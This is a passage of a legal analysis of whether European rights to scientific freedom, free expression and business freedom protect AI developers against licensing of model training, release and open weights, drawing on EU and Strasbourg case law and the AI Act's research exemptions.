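**Corporate and applied research count.** This is the premise a court is most likely to find difficult. The wording of Article 13 favors the developer, but politicians disagree about how the GDPR should define scientific research. The Commission's version allows research to serve a commercial interest as well. According to Wyber, the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the file are split: Aura Salla follows the OECD's approach, while Marina Kaljurand would drop the sentence on commercial interests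 and confine research to autonomous work in the public interest. Some amendments state that training and testing AI can be scientific research, and others, from the far left and the far right, would exclude AI development by name. The GDPR can't determine what a Charter right means, because the Charter ranks above it, but judges who look for a shared European understanding of research won't find one in this debate.

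Whether building a frontier model is protected may depend on what scientific freedom is for. The introduction to *Mapping Article 13* (Kosta and Müller-Elmau, 2026) sorts the usual justifications into three groups: the search for truth, the needs of democracy, and the autonomy of the individual inquirer. The Court of Justice has not chosen between them, and the choice would affect who has the best claim to protection. If the purpose is truth, a company that publishes its findings has a strong claim, and one that keeps them as trade secrets has a weaker one. If it is democracy, the independent critic at a university matters most. If it is autonomy, the law should protect people who decide for themselves what to investigate, which describes a professor better than an employee whose manager sets the agenda.

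The AI agents are the weakest of the four cases on the autonomy view, because the people involved have handed over the choices that the right protects, but they may be as strong a case as any on the truth view. On either view, the company or its staff would bring the claim, since an AI system holds no Charter rights.

Kosta and Müller-Elmau also draw on Article 13 to question treating science as a means to economic and political ends. This argument helps a university whose research the state considers useless more than it helps a company that describes the training run in its own documents as next year's revenue.

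On balance, the university study is protected research, and a company's experimental run probably is too. The scale-up for sale probably isn't protected, or is only marginally, but a careful developer will make sure hardly any of its runs look like a pure scale-up. In the case involving agents, a court would likely ask how much the humans still decide.

An Article 13 claim also requires that the licence restrict the research. The university study involves no large training run, which hardly any university could afford, so a training licence would scarcely affect it. A release licence or an open-weights ban would affect it, because the group needs a model whose internals it can study. The researchers with the best claim to Article 13 would therefore mostly object to restrictions on access to models.

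### *Commission v Hungary*

The Court of Justice has ruled on academic freedom under Article 13 in one case, *Commission v Hungary* (2020). It had applied the article to the arts a year earlier, in a dispute over music sampling.

Hungary already licensed foreign universities before the dispute began. A university needed recognition in its home state, a programme equivalent to a degree there, and authorisation from the Hungarian authority. On 4 April 2017, a week after the bill appeared, parliament added two conditions (Kosta and Piqani, 2022, *Where trade and academic freedom meet*). A university based outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) could operate only if its home state had a treaty with Hungary supporting its activities. Every foreign university, including those from other EU countries, also had to teach in its home state. A university that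 had not met the conditions by the deadline, which parliament later moved to 1 January 2019, could no longer admit new students.

The Hungarian law was worded generally, but its target was the Central European University, founded by the investor George Soros. The university was American but had never taught in the United States. According to the opinion of Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court before it decided the case, it was the only one of the six foreign institutions licensed in Hungary that could not meet the new conditions (excerpt on vLex). The university opened a campus in Vienna in November 2019.

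The Commission based its case largely on trade law, because the Charter binds a member state only when it implements EU law. Hungary had committed itself under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, which is part of EU law, to treat foreign providers of private higher education no worse than its own. By Kosta and Piqani's count, only 35 of the judgment's 244 paragraphs concern fundamental rights.

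The Court began its analysis of Article 13 with the Convention. The Convention does not mention academic freedom, but the Strasbourg judges protect it as a form of expression. The Court went further and agreed with Kokott that academic freedom also has an institutional side, because scholars can hardly teach and do research freely if their university has lost its autonomy. For this it relied on non-binding recommendations by UNESCO and the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly. It added that states must protect universities from threats to their autonomy, whatever the source.

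The Court set a low threshold for an interference. According to the text in FRA's *CJEU Case C-66/18 / Judgment*, the conditions only had to be "capable of endangering" the universities' academic activity, and so of depriving them of the autonomous structure they need. The Commission did not have to prove that the conditions had stopped any particular experiment or lecture.

The Court also examined the freedom to found educational establishments in Article 14(3) together with the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16. Hungary had interfered with both because its conditions made founding a university, or keeping an existing one open, uncertain or impossible.

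Hungary argued that it was protecting public order, preventing deceptive practices and ensuring the quality of teaching. The Court had already rejected these arguments in the part of its judgment on trade. It found that Hungary had not shown a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to society. The treaty condition was arbitrary because meeting it depended on the Hungarian government's political will, and Hungary could have dealt with fraud by monitoring the universities. The Court applied the same findings to the Charter and held that Hungary had violated all three articles.

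The Court therefore never reached the balancing step. Kosta and Piqani criticise this shortcut, because a fundamental right may weigh more or less than a market freedom in that step. The judgment establishes that conditions for operating can restrict academic freedom, but it is a severely limited precedent for an AI licence, because Hungary showed no real danger for the Court to weigh against that freedom.

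A developer's best argument would probably draw on Kokott's reasoning about infrastructure. She observed that the Hungarian law did not directly affect what scholars could say, but was likely to deprive them of the infrastructure they needed to exercise their freedom. An AI laboratory could argue that its researchers need a large cluster of chips as a historian needs a university. The Commission would reply that the Court protected the self-government of universities, not their equipment, and that a company laboratory has no comparable self-government to lose because management sets the questions. For a company, the Commission's argument seems stronger. A public research institute with its own supercomputer would have a fair chance with the infrastructure argument. Even Kokott accepted that Article 13 does not guarantee the survival of every institution, but a rule that closes one must be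 proportionate.

Hungary's treaty condition failed partly because no university could satisfy it by its own efforts. An AI licence that depended on a minister's goodwill would have the same defect. Drafters could avoid this by making the licence depend on published safety tests.

### What the Strasbourg court protects

Three judgments show how the European Court of Human Rights has applied freedom of expression to researchers and other academics.

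*Hertel* (1998) concerned a Swiss researcher who had studied a handful of volunteers and concluded that food from microwave ovens harmed the blood. An association of appliance makers obtained an injunction that barred him from telling the public this. The Strasbourg court found a violation of his freedom of expression. Switzerland had less discretion than it would have had over purely commercial statements, because Hertel was taking part in a debate about public health. The court gave little weight to the fact that his opinion was a minority one and might have no merit, because it would be particularly unreasonable to allow only accepted ideas where certainty is unlikely. Swiss judges then narrowed the injunction to let him repeat his claims if he mentioned the scientific disagreement, and his second complaint to Strasbourg failed in 2002.

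In *Sorguç* (2009), a Turkish engineering professor had distributed a paper at a conference criticising how universities examined and appointed junior academics. A colleague he had not named sued him and won damages. The European Court of Human Rights held that academic freedom includes the freedom to criticise the institution or system in which one works, and to distribute knowledge and truth without restriction.

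In *Mustafa Erdoğan* (2014), the Strasbourg court extended this protection beyond research in the narrow sense. A professor of constitutional law had attacked the Turkish Constitutional Court in a journal article for dissolving a political party, and three of its judges sued him for defamation. The Strasbourg court ruled in his favour, holding that academics may voice controversial or unpopular opinions within their field of expertise. Three of the Strasbourg judges added in a separate opinion that academic freedom goes beyond freedom of expression in certain areas, but that its legal concept "is not settled" (quoted in Kosta and Piqani).

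All three applicants had published an opinion or a finding, and none had asked to run an experiment. The cases would therefore help a researcher challenge a publication licence. *Hertel* would help most, because warnings about AI also belong to a public debate in which certainty is rare. But a publication licence would target results that might help someone build a weapon, and Hertel's opinions about microwave ovens posed almost no such risk. The Dutch government was dealing with such results when it required an export licence for a paper on bird flu.

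These judgments do little to help a company that wants permission to train a model. Its strongest support is in the judgment on Hungary, where the Court of Justice adopted the statement from *Mustafa Erdoğan* that academic freedom should guarantee freedom "of action" and freedom to conduct research. That wording is broad enough to cover an experiment, but it is about academics.

### A right without written limits

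The German constitution, the Basic Law, appears to protect research much more strongly than the Charter does. Article 5(3) states that "Arts and sciences, research and teaching shall be free". Article 5(2) allows general laws to limit freedom of opinion and the press, but Article 5(3) contains no such clause. Its only stated limit is that the freedom to teach does not release anyone from loyalty to the constitution.

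German judges hold that other constitutional values can limit freedom of research, even though the constitution sets no written limits on it, and that the legislature must strike the balance by statute. Life and health are such values, because Article 2(2) of the Basic Law protects them. The Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetic engineering on this kind of reasoning in 2010.

Article 5(3) allows fewer reasons for restricting research than the Charter does. The Charter accepts any general interest that the EU recognises, but under Article 5(3) the German government would have to trace its aim to the constitution. A licence to prevent engineered pandemics would easily pass this test, but one meant only to keep electricity prices down would probably fail it as far as it restricted research, even if the economic case was excellent.

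Most German commentators accept that industrial research can come under Article 5(3), so a company could at least try to rely on it. The article would matter mainly for a licence that Germany introduced on its own. Where EU law fully determines the rules, the German Constitutional Court has since 2019 used the Charter, instead of the stricter German text, to review how German authorities apply them.

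### What the AI Act exempts

The EU legislature has already drawn a line between AI research and AI products. Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Recital 25, which explains both exemptions, states that the Act "should respect freedom of science". It treats scientific research and "product-oriented research" separately, and requires all research to follow recognised ethical and professional standards.

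Article 2(8) exempts the training of a commercial model until the company releases the model or puts it to use. A training licence would regulate exactly this stage, so the legislature would have to narrow the exemption. A developer would argue that the EU, by exempting such work, has admitted that it is research, and that the freedom of science requires the EU to leave it alone. The exemption gives this argument only limited support, because the legislature may give researchers more room than the Charter demands and take some of it back later. The recital also helps the Commission a little, because it puts product-oriented work in a separate category, which suggests that such work is further from what the freedom of science protects.

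*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) argues that university researchers can fall outside both exemptions through ordinary publication. Machine-learning conferences encourage researchers to upload their code and models along with the paper, usually to platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face. Under the Act, a provider can place a model on the market without charging for it. An upload that anyone in the EU can download may therefore end the exemption in Article 2(8), which covers only activity before a model is placed on the market. Article 2(6) may not help either, since it covers putting a model into service and does not mention publishing one. Its requirement that scientific research be the "sole purpose" is also hard to meet for a group that works with a company, because the group may not be able to foresee when its research will turn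 into product development.

The rules for general-purpose models have their own research exceptions, which Wernick and Meding find equally vague. The exception for models with systemic risk appears only in a recital, which is not binding.

They also consider three arguments against their own view and reject them all. The first is that freedom of science is a fundamental right, so a court could read the exemptions generously. The second is that giving away a model for research is arguably not a "commercial activity", and without commercial activity nothing legally reaches the market. The third is that the Act resembles a product safety law, and a research result is not a product. They reject these arguments partly because "commercial activity" has a broad meaning in EU product law and can include the work of non-profit bodies. On this point a court might well side with the researchers, given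 that the recital says research will be left alone.

The practical danger also depends on the model's size. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training computation for a general-purpose model, and most university projects fall far below it. But a small model can still fall under the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment or education. Wernick and Meding recommend that researchers publish only the model, without a user interface, and state that it is only for research, but they concede that such disclaimers work poorly for general-purpose models. They would prefer the EU to revise the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation confirming the freedom to publish. Drafters of a release licence or an open-weights ban would face a more serious version of the same problem, because a researcher who misjudged the exemption would have published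 without the required licence or in breach of the ban.

### The core and the commercial edge

The freedom of science is probably strongest where a state tells a university researcher which questions to ask, which conclusions to draw or whether to publish them. There, the guarantee of free research, academic freedom and freedom of expression all protect the researcher, and judges would have good reason to review the restriction strictly. A publication licence is the form of licensing closest to these cases. The state could still win, since even here the right gives way to a serious danger, but it would need to explain what harm the particular paper could do.

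Requiring a university to get permission for a very large training run is further from the core of scientific freedom, because it restricts a method and researchers can still pursue many of their questions on smaller models. They would have a good complaint if the regulator imposed the same fees and waiting time on them as on a company with a product to sell. An adapted procedure for research under secure conditions would burden science less and might protect the public equally well, so its absence would be hard to defend under the test of necessity.

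Article 13 likely gives a company that scales up last year's model for sale little protection beyond the freedom to conduct a business. Even if judges accepted that the training run was research in some sense, they would probably give the legislature wide discretion, as they do for other technical and economic regulation.

The company's experimental run is the hardest case to classify, and the result may depend on evidence that the company controls. A written hypothesis, a planned comparison and a record of publishing such results would support its claim to be doing science, while secrecy and a launch date would count against it. A regulator could test this claim by offering a research permit on condition that the company keeps the model inside a secure facility and does not sell access to it. A company that refused would find it difficult to persuade a court that it had wanted to do research.

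## Are models and their outputs protected expression, and is a licence a form of censorship?

A company that fails to convince a court that its training run is research can still argue that the finished model, or the text it produces, is expression. Article 10 of the Convention protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority". Article 11 of the Charter uses the same words, so the Strasbourg case law largely determines what both articles cover.

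If an activity falls under Article 10, the state must justify restricting it, but this may be easy to do. The European Court of Human Rights has tended to apply the article to a wide range of activities but protect some of them only weakly. A developer could therefore persuade the court that Article 10 covers model weights and still gain very little.

### Research papers and source code

Article 10 plainly protects a paper on a new training method, even if its findings turn out to be wrong. The article contains no exception for dangerous information, so it also protects a paper with step-by-step instructions for a cyberattack, even if a government objects that the paper works more like a tool than a contribution to a debate. The danger matters only when the state has to justify restricting the paper.

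Source code, the program text that programmers write and read, is a closer case. Programmers learn methods from one another's code, and researchers often publish it with their papers so that readers can check the results. EU copyright law protects programs as literary works, and the Court of Justice called source code a form of expression of a program in *Bezpečnostní softwarová asociace* (2010). That judgment only slightly supports protecting code under freedom of expression, because copyright lawyers use "expression" to define what an author owns. The argument against such protection is that code makes a computer do things whether or not anybody reads it.

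A court could deal with this by separating the publication of code from its use. A developer who puts a training program online is imparting information. Running that program on 50,000 chips is closer to operating a machine, and a training licence restricts only the running. On this view, the licence hardly restricts expression unless a court also counts everything the model would later have written. That would be a very broad reading of Article 10.

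Several US appeal courts have treated source code as speech, but they gave it less protection where the government was regulating what the code does. Mark and Scher (2025) infer from those cases, in *Governing AI R&D*, that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights, because weights instruct a machine and don't convey ideas between people. European judges have had less need to decide whether code is speech, because Article 10 also covers the means of communication.

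### Model weights

A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can usefully read, and even specialists understand little of how they produce an answer. If Article 10 covered only messages from one person to another, weights would probably fall outside it.

The Strasbourg court has read Article 10 more broadly. In *Autronic AG v. Switzerland* (1990), a case about Soviet satellite television, the Swiss government argued that the firm had no interest in the Russian-language programmes and only wanted to sell dishes. The court still protected the firm. It held that the article covers the means of transmission and reception as well as content, since any restriction on the means interferes with the right to receive and impart information. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that publishes model weights would not need an interest in any particular output to be protected.

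*Neij and Sunde Kolmisoppi v. Sweden* (2013) is closer still. Swedish courts had convicted two men who helped run The Pirate Bay, a website that let users find one another and exchange films, music and games. The men received prison sentences of ten and eight months, and the appeal court made the defendants jointly liable for about €5 million. The site held only torrent files, which work much like links. The Strasbourg court nevertheless found that the men had "put in place the means for others to impart and receive information", and that convicting them interfered with their freedom of expression.

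The court still rejected their complaint as manifestly ill-founded. Sweden had a wide margin of appreciation because it was balancing expression against copyright, which the Convention protects as property. The shared material was also not entitled to the same level of protection as political debate, and the court said these two considerations together made the margin "particularly wide".

Someone who denies that weights are protected can distinguish both cases, because a satellite dish only receives signals and The Pirate Bay only put people in touch, whereas weights can drive an agent that breaks into a computer, which is not communication in any ordinary sense. The same person can add that a safety rule for power stations does not engage Article 10 just because publishers need electricity.

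*Engels v. Russia* (2020) partly answers this question. A Russian court had banned a web page that listed tools for getting round internet filters, such as virtual private networks and the Tor browser, because people could use the tools to reach extremist material on other sites. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, saying that information technologies are content-neutral. It compared the ban to restricting printers and photocopiers because somebody might reproduce an extremist pamphlet. However, Grégory Engels, who ran the website, had published information about the tools, so the court did not have to decide whether he could have distributed a dangerous tool itself.

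The Strasbourg court would probably find that an open-weights ban interferes with expression. The ban forbids people to publish a file, and a language model's weights are a means of producing text. A rule requiring a laboratory to guard its weights against theft is much less likely to interfere with Article 10 rights, because the laboratory was not trying to communicate them to anyone.

*Neij* suggests that this expression would have little weight, and the competing interest would be human life, which is at least as strong as copyright. But a publisher of model weights has a stronger case than the two Swedes in some ways. Their convictions covered only copyrighted material, and they had ignored requests to remove it. An open-weights ban would apply to a publisher who has done nothing wrong, and would stop lawful uses as well as criminal ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*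 (2026), which argues against releasing the most dangerous models openly, lists many lawful uses, including reproducible research, independent audits and versions for neglected languages. Unlike a pirated film, an audit that reveals a flaw in a widely used model contributes to public debate.

### The text a model produces

A language model's output looks much more like ordinary speech than its weights do, but it is less clear whose speech the output is. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical overview, distinguishes the possible rights of the AI system, its users and its developers.

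The AI system's own claim to free expression is the weakest. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), an American analysis that strongly favours protecting the output, accepts that current programs have no constitutional rights and apparently "no self to express". It bases its case mainly on users' rights to speak and to listen.

Users have a good claim when they speak through the model. The Strasbourg court has not yet ruled on generative AI, but a steering committee of the Council of Europe, the organisation to which the court belongs, adopted non-binding guidance in December 2025. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the assumption that Article 10 should safeguard all human expression, including expression that reaches the public through an AI product. It calls the degree of protection "still debated" and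 proposes four criteria:

- whether a person directed the expression or the system acted partly or wholly on its own;
- the choices that went into the design of the system, and the reasons for them;
- the substance of what the human wanted to convey;
- how closely the output follows the user's input and intention.

A man who dictates complaints about a bus timetable and has a model turn them into a letter to the mayor does well on these criteria. A company that tells an agent to promote its brand, and learns only afterwards that the agent has posted ten thousand comments, does badly on at least the first and the fourth. The guidance includes no method for weighing the criteria against each other, so most cases between these two remain open.

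Bassini (2025), in *Speech without a Speaker*, goes further by arguing that AI output can be protected speech even if no human qualifies as its speaker. Legal theorists usually justify free speech by its value for self-fulfilment, democracy or the search for truth. Bassini thinks none of these justifications excludes AI speech, but puts more weight on a fourth, suspicion of government, because a state that decides what chatbots may say about it is dangerous whether or not a person wrote the answer. Bassini also relies on the public's right to receive information, which users could invoke for themselves.

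*LLMs as media technology* (Bouché, Helberger and colleagues, 2025) notes that newsrooms already use language models to produce and distribute news, and argues that the law should treat them partly as media technology. If judges agreed, a newspaper that lost its model because the model was refused a licence could invoke press freedom, which the European Court of Human Rights protects more strongly than a software company's freedom to sell.

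Developers might argue that the output is their own speech because they decide which requests a model refuses and how it handles contested political questions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that social media platforms make expressive choices when they decide which posts to display and in what order. Brown defends a related view of the algorithms that rank posts. Other scholars say that such algorithms merely predict what users will click on, but Brown thinks it matters what a company wants to predict and why. An editor who prints only what readers find entertaining has still made an editorial choice. The Council of Europe's second criterion leaves some room for a similar argument in Europe.

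This argument is hard for a developer to combine with an appeal to the freedom of science. The company says that training is research because nobody can predict what the model will do, but to claim the output as its own expression, it must say that the output conveys what the company meant. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* concedes that the developer's claim is hardest to defend for speech that nobody involved could have predicted. Brown also mentions the old complaint that American companies use speech rights for ends that have little to do with expression, such as selling patients' prescription records.

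In Europe, a developer probably doesn't need this claim. Under *Autronic* and *Neij*, it need only show that it provides a means for others to receive and impart information. Refusing it a release licence would then interfere with its freedom of expression, even if the model's outputs were the users' expression or nobody's.

### Is permission in advance a prior restraint?

A prior restraint stops expression before publication instead of penalising it afterwards. American courts presume prior restraints are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher expect that presumption to apply to a law that made AI research secret, but they think courts would allow a licence for releasing models as a milder, administrative restraint.

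The Convention contains no such presumption. *Observer and Guardian* (1991) concerned English injunctions that barred two newspapers from reporting on *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. The Strasbourg court said that Article 10 does not forbid prior restraints as such, but that their dangers call for the most careful scrutiny, partly because news loses its value quickly. It accepted the injunctions for the period before the book was published in the United States, but found a violation for the period afterwards, when the contents were no longer secret.

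The court has also ruled on a kind of release licence. In *Wingrove* (1996), the British authorities refused to certify a short film about St Teresa of Avila because they thought it blasphemous, and without a certificate nobody could legally sell or lend the video. The court called for special scrutiny because this was a prior restraint, but upheld the refusal.

Some of the AI measures resemble these cases more than others. A publication licence is a full prior restraint, because a researcher must get an official's permission before publishing. An open-weights ban also stops publication in advance, but the file it blocks is not something people read. A training licence applies before there is anything to publish.

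A release licence is harder to classify. A supporter would compare it to the approval of an aircraft or a medicine, because the authority examines what the product can do, not anyone's opinions. A critic could answer that printing presses were also products, and early modern governments licensed them to control what was printed. That is a fair warning, but press licensing was censorship because the authorities wanted to keep people from reading certain ideas. An AI licence resembles it to the extent that the regulator examines what the model says about politics, religion or the government, rather than whether it can hack into a bank.

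Even a licence of the second kind would act as a prior restraint, and calling it product safety would not exempt it from review. Classifying it this way mainly affects how carefully judges examine the procedure.

### The clause on broadcasting licences

A government might try to avoid that review by relying on the last sentence of Article 10(1), which provides that the article does not prevent states from "requiring the licensing of broadcasting, television or cinema enterprises". No other provision of the Convention expressly allows a licence for a means of expression.

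In *Groppera Radio* (1990), the Strasbourg court limited the clause. A station transmitted from a mountain in Italy to listeners in Switzerland, and the Swiss authorities forbade cable companies to carry it. The judges said the drafters had added the clause for technical and practical reasons, such as the small number of frequencies and the cost of building transmitters, and because several states wanted to keep broadcasting for themselves. States may use licences to control how broadcasting is organised, particularly its technical side, but their licensing measures must still satisfy Article 10(2). The Swiss ban met that test. Two months later the court repeated the principle in *Autronic*, but this time found that Switzerland had violated Article 10.

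In *Informationsverein Lentia* (1993), the court held that the licensing clause in Article 10(1) lets authorities consider matters that Article 10(2) does not list, such as the nature of a proposed station and the needs of its audience. But it found that Austria had violated Article 10 by using its licensing power to keep a public monopoly on broadcasting. A monopoly is such a severe restriction that only a pressing need can justify it. The court saw no such need, because frequencies were no longer scarce enough and other countries of similar size had managed to combine private stations with a public broadcaster.

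*NIT v. Moldova* (2022) shows how much a state may do within a licensing system. Moldova required television channels to report on politics in a balanced way, and revoked the licence of NIT, which persistently favoured the opposition Communist Party. The Grand Chamber, the court's largest formation, upheld the revocation by fourteen votes to three. The regulator had already imposed milder sanctions over several years, and the channel could still publish on the internet and apply for a new licence after a year.

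The clause's wording counts against applying it to AI, since a company that offers a chatbot is not a broadcasting, television or cinema enterprise. Its original purpose also fits poorly, because one company's model uses up no frequency that another company needs. The best case for extending it relies on the court's habit of reading the Convention in the light of present-day conditions and on the drafters' concern about cost. The AI market is fairly similar to the television market of 1950. Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and the Council of Europe's guidance describes a concentrated market with high barriers to entry, in which a few firms act as gatekeepers to information.

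The extension would add almost nothing to the legal case for a safety licence, however. The aims in Article 10(2) already cover restrictions on a dangerous model, and the state would have to show necessity with or without the clause. The clause could matter for a licence with cultural or political aims, such as one that required chatbots to present a balanced range of political views. Article 11 of the Charter does not repeat the clause, although the official Explanations refer to it.

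### The safeguards that courts require

A government has to meet the conditions in Article 10(2), so much depends on how it designs the licensing procedure. Several judgments on internet blocking and filtering show what judges look for.

The Strasbourg court has set limits on website bans that also block lawful sites. In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), a Turkish court wanted to block one website that insulted the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the republic. The telecoms authority blocked all of Google Sites, which hosted it, including Yıldırım's academic website. The Strasbourg court found a violation because Turkish law provided neither tight control over the scope of such bans nor effective judicial review. In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), where a site was blocked because it shared an IP address with a banned one, the court compared blocking an entire website to banning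 a newspaper or television station.

A developer would say that refusing a release licence has the same defect, because it suppresses millions of harmless answers to prevent a few dangerous ones. The comparison works quite well for a model run on the developer's own servers, where filters or customer checks might stop only the dangerous uses. It is weaker for published weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* explains that anyone who downloads them can retrain the model and remove its safeguards, and that the developer can no longer monitor use or revoke access. Turkey could in principle have blocked only one page, but there is no reliable way to publish only the harmless part of a model.

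If the licence required filters, the nearest precedent would be *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022). The EU had made large platforms responsible for keeping certain copyrighted works off their sites, which in practice meant scanning uploads automatically before publication. Poland argued that this was preventive censorship. The Court of Justice agreed that the rule restricted freedom of expression, but upheld it because of its safeguards. Filters must adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads. Rightholders must first identify their works, platforms need not monitor everything or judge difficult cases on their own, and users can complain and have a human review the decision.

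An AI filter would have trouble meeting this standard. A platform can compare an upload with a known song, but a model has to distinguish a nurse's question about a toxin from a poisoner's. According to the Council of Europe's guidance, badly designed filters can amount to censorship. A licence condition would be safer if it defined a narrow set of dangerous requests and gave blocked users, such as virologists, a way to get access.

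**Clear criteria.** Russia lost *Engels* partly because its law let a court ban any "information the dissemination of which should be prohibited" without defining such information. In *Autronic*, the judges doubted whether the Swiss rules were precise enough to count as law, because the rules did not state exactly which criteria the authorities would use to decide on a licence. The judges did not settle the point, because they found that the restriction was not necessary anyway. An AI law that licensed only models posing an "acceptable risk" would raise the same doubt, unless published technical standards explained the phrase.

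The Strasbourg court criticised the Russian court for not telling Engels about the proceedings, which ended with an immediately enforceable ban. It also criticised the appeal judges for neither weighing the interests at stake nor considering the tools' legitimate uses. An applicant for an AI licence would at least take part from the start. But a regulator who recorded only a model's dangers and ignored its lawful uses would repeat part of the appeal judges' mistake.

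The EU courts accept that an authority can act before hearing the affected party if the matter is urgent. On 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Council of the EU banned the broadcasts of the Russian state-funded channel RT France without hearing it first. In *RT France* (2022), the General Court held that the Council could do this in such exceptional circumstances. A regulator could rely on that judgment if it had to recall a model during a cyberattack, but not if it had already spent three months reading a licence application.

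The General Court also stressed that the ban on RT France was temporary and reversible, and that the channel could still carry out research and interviews in the EU. The ban therefore left the essence of freedom of expression intact. By the same reasoning, an AI pause that lapses unless the legislature renews it would be easier to justify than a permanent capability limit.

### Which kind of speech is at stake?

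Judges apply these requirements more or less strictly depending on the kind of speech. Political speech and debate on other matters of public interest receive the strongest protection, and in *Wingrove* the Strasbourg court said there is little scope for restricting them. Scientific speech receives nearly as much when it contributes to such a debate, as *Hertel* showed, though a technical result that interests only specialists might receive somewhat less. Commercial speech receives the least protection. In *markt intern* (1989), about a trade bulletin that had criticised a mail-order firm, the judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Germany. The majority left commercial matters largely to the national authorities.

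A general-purpose model doesn't fit at any single point on this scale, because it drafts election leaflets, explains chemistry and writes advertisements. In *Neij*, the court assessed the copyrighted files for which Sweden had punished the two men. A government would ask for the same approach to a release licence. The licence targets the model's ability to attack computer networks or help with weapons, and such uses have almost no value as expression. A developer refused a licence would want judges to consider everything the refusal suppresses, including political speech. *Engels* supports the developer, because the court there held that suppressing information about a technology interferes with access to all the content people might reach with it.

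The judges could reasonably combine the two views. They would accept that the licence affects valuable speech, but note that people can still say the same things with other models or without one. They similarly took into account in NIT's case that the channel had other ways to publish. Refusing a release licence because of a dangerous function would then probably count as a modest restriction of expression. The restriction would be more serious if the regulator refused every capable model, because users would have no good substitute.

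However, judges would strictly review conditions aimed at content if they restricted political speech, for example if the regulator refused to license a model because it produced criticism of the government or views on migration that officials considered harmful. It would make little difference if the regulator meant to make public debate healthier, although states have more freedom to restrict deliberate deception than opinions.

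The distinction between content and function does not hold for persuasion. The ability to persuade is a function that a regulator can test, and a licence is meant to address dangers such as tailored disinformation. But persuasion is also the purpose of political speech, and a limit on how convincing a model may be would restrict a campaigner who uses it honestly. Such a limit would need much better evidence of harm than a test for hacking would. A rule against specific methods, such as impersonating a voter's relatives, would be easier to defend.

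An open-weights ban is the measure most clearly aimed at what a model does, because it applies regardless of the content of the model's outputs. It is hard to defend because it is so broad. Developers cannot apply for permission or get a hearing, and there is no exception for a university that wants to publish a model so that others can check its findings, which is the one case where the publication would count as scientific expression. A ban limited to models with demonstrated dangerous abilities would be legally much safer than one based on size.

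*Observer and Guardian* adds a limit that applies once comparable models are public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that open-weight models catch up with closed ones within a few months. Once somebody outside Europe has published weights with the same dangerous abilities as a European's model, the European could argue that the information is no longer secret, as happened with *Spycatcher*. The state could reply that another model still adds to the danger, for example because it is cheaper to run, but it would have to prove this, which would become harder with every comparable release.

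## How far do the freedom to conduct a business and the right to property protect AI developers?

A developer whose arguments about science and expression fail can still object that licensing prevents it from selling a product it has built or using chips it has bought as planned. Article 16 of the Charter, on the freedom to conduct a business, covers the lost sales, and Article 17, on property, covers the chips. A licensing requirement clearly restricts the developer's business, but European judges let legislatures restrict business more readily than almost anything else the Charter protects.

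### What Article 16 covers

Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business "in accordance with Union law and national laws ...". The Court of Justice treats this wording as a reason to accept more restrictions, but still requires the legislature to justify them under Article 52(1). A literal reading would make the article nearly worthless, because any law that restricted a business would also define the freedom it restricted.

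Article 15 gives everyone the right to work in an occupation of their choice. Engineers at a laboratory that lost its licence might invoke it but would probably fail, since licensing doesn't stop anyone from working as an AI engineer, and even a capability limit would leave them free to build smaller models.

The Charter's official Explanations divide the freedom to conduct a business into three parts. Refusing a release licence would most directly restrict the first, the freedom to exercise an economic activity. The second, freedom of contract, includes choosing one's customers and setting one's prices, so a licence would restrict it by requiring a developer to turn away unverified customers or to give researchers free access. The third, free competition, matters mostly to smaller developers who fear that a licence will protect the large ones.

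The threshold for an interference is low. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), Amazon challenged the Digital Services Act rule that puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including assessing systemic risks, paying for an independent audit, giving researchers access to data and paying the Commission a supervisory fee. The General Court held that a measure interferes with Article 16 if it may impose a significant cost, considerably affects how a company organises its work, or requires difficult technical solutions. An AI licence would meet all three criteria.

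Amazon still lost its case, in which it had argued that an online shop causes no systemic risk, whatever its size. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2026), the General Court accepted that Amazon's store can pose such risks and found no manifest error in the legislature's criteria. A developer would be making much the same argument if it said that its model was harmless despite exceeding a computation threshold. European Newsroom reported that Amazon intended to appeal, so the Court of Justice may yet take a different view.

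### How much intervention the Court allows

The leading judgment on Article 16 concerns how much a broadcaster could charge for extracts of football matches. In August 2009 the pay-TV company Sky bought exclusive rights to show Europa League matches in Austria. The public broadcaster ORF agreed to pay Sky €700 a minute to show extracts in its news programmes. A new law, based on an EU directive, then limited Sky's charge to the extra cost of giving ORF access to the satellite signal, which was zero.

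In *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013), the Court of Justice held that the rule restricted Sky's freedom of contract but was lawful. It said public authorities may limit business through "a broad range of interventions" in the public interest. The essence of the freedom was intact, because Sky could still broadcast the matches and sell the rights. A milder rule would have let Sky recover part of what it had paid for those rights, but might have priced some broadcasters out of reporting the news. The Court also relied on the rule's limits, which capped extracts at ninety seconds and allowed only general news programmes to use them.

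A release licence restricts a developer more than having to share ninety seconds of football footage restricts a broadcaster, since a refusal can keep the whole product off the market. But the public interest is also weightier. If the Court let the public's access to sports news outweigh freedom of contract, it is unlikely to give less weight to preventing a biological attack. A developer would therefore have a better chance of success challenging the licence's design than its aim.

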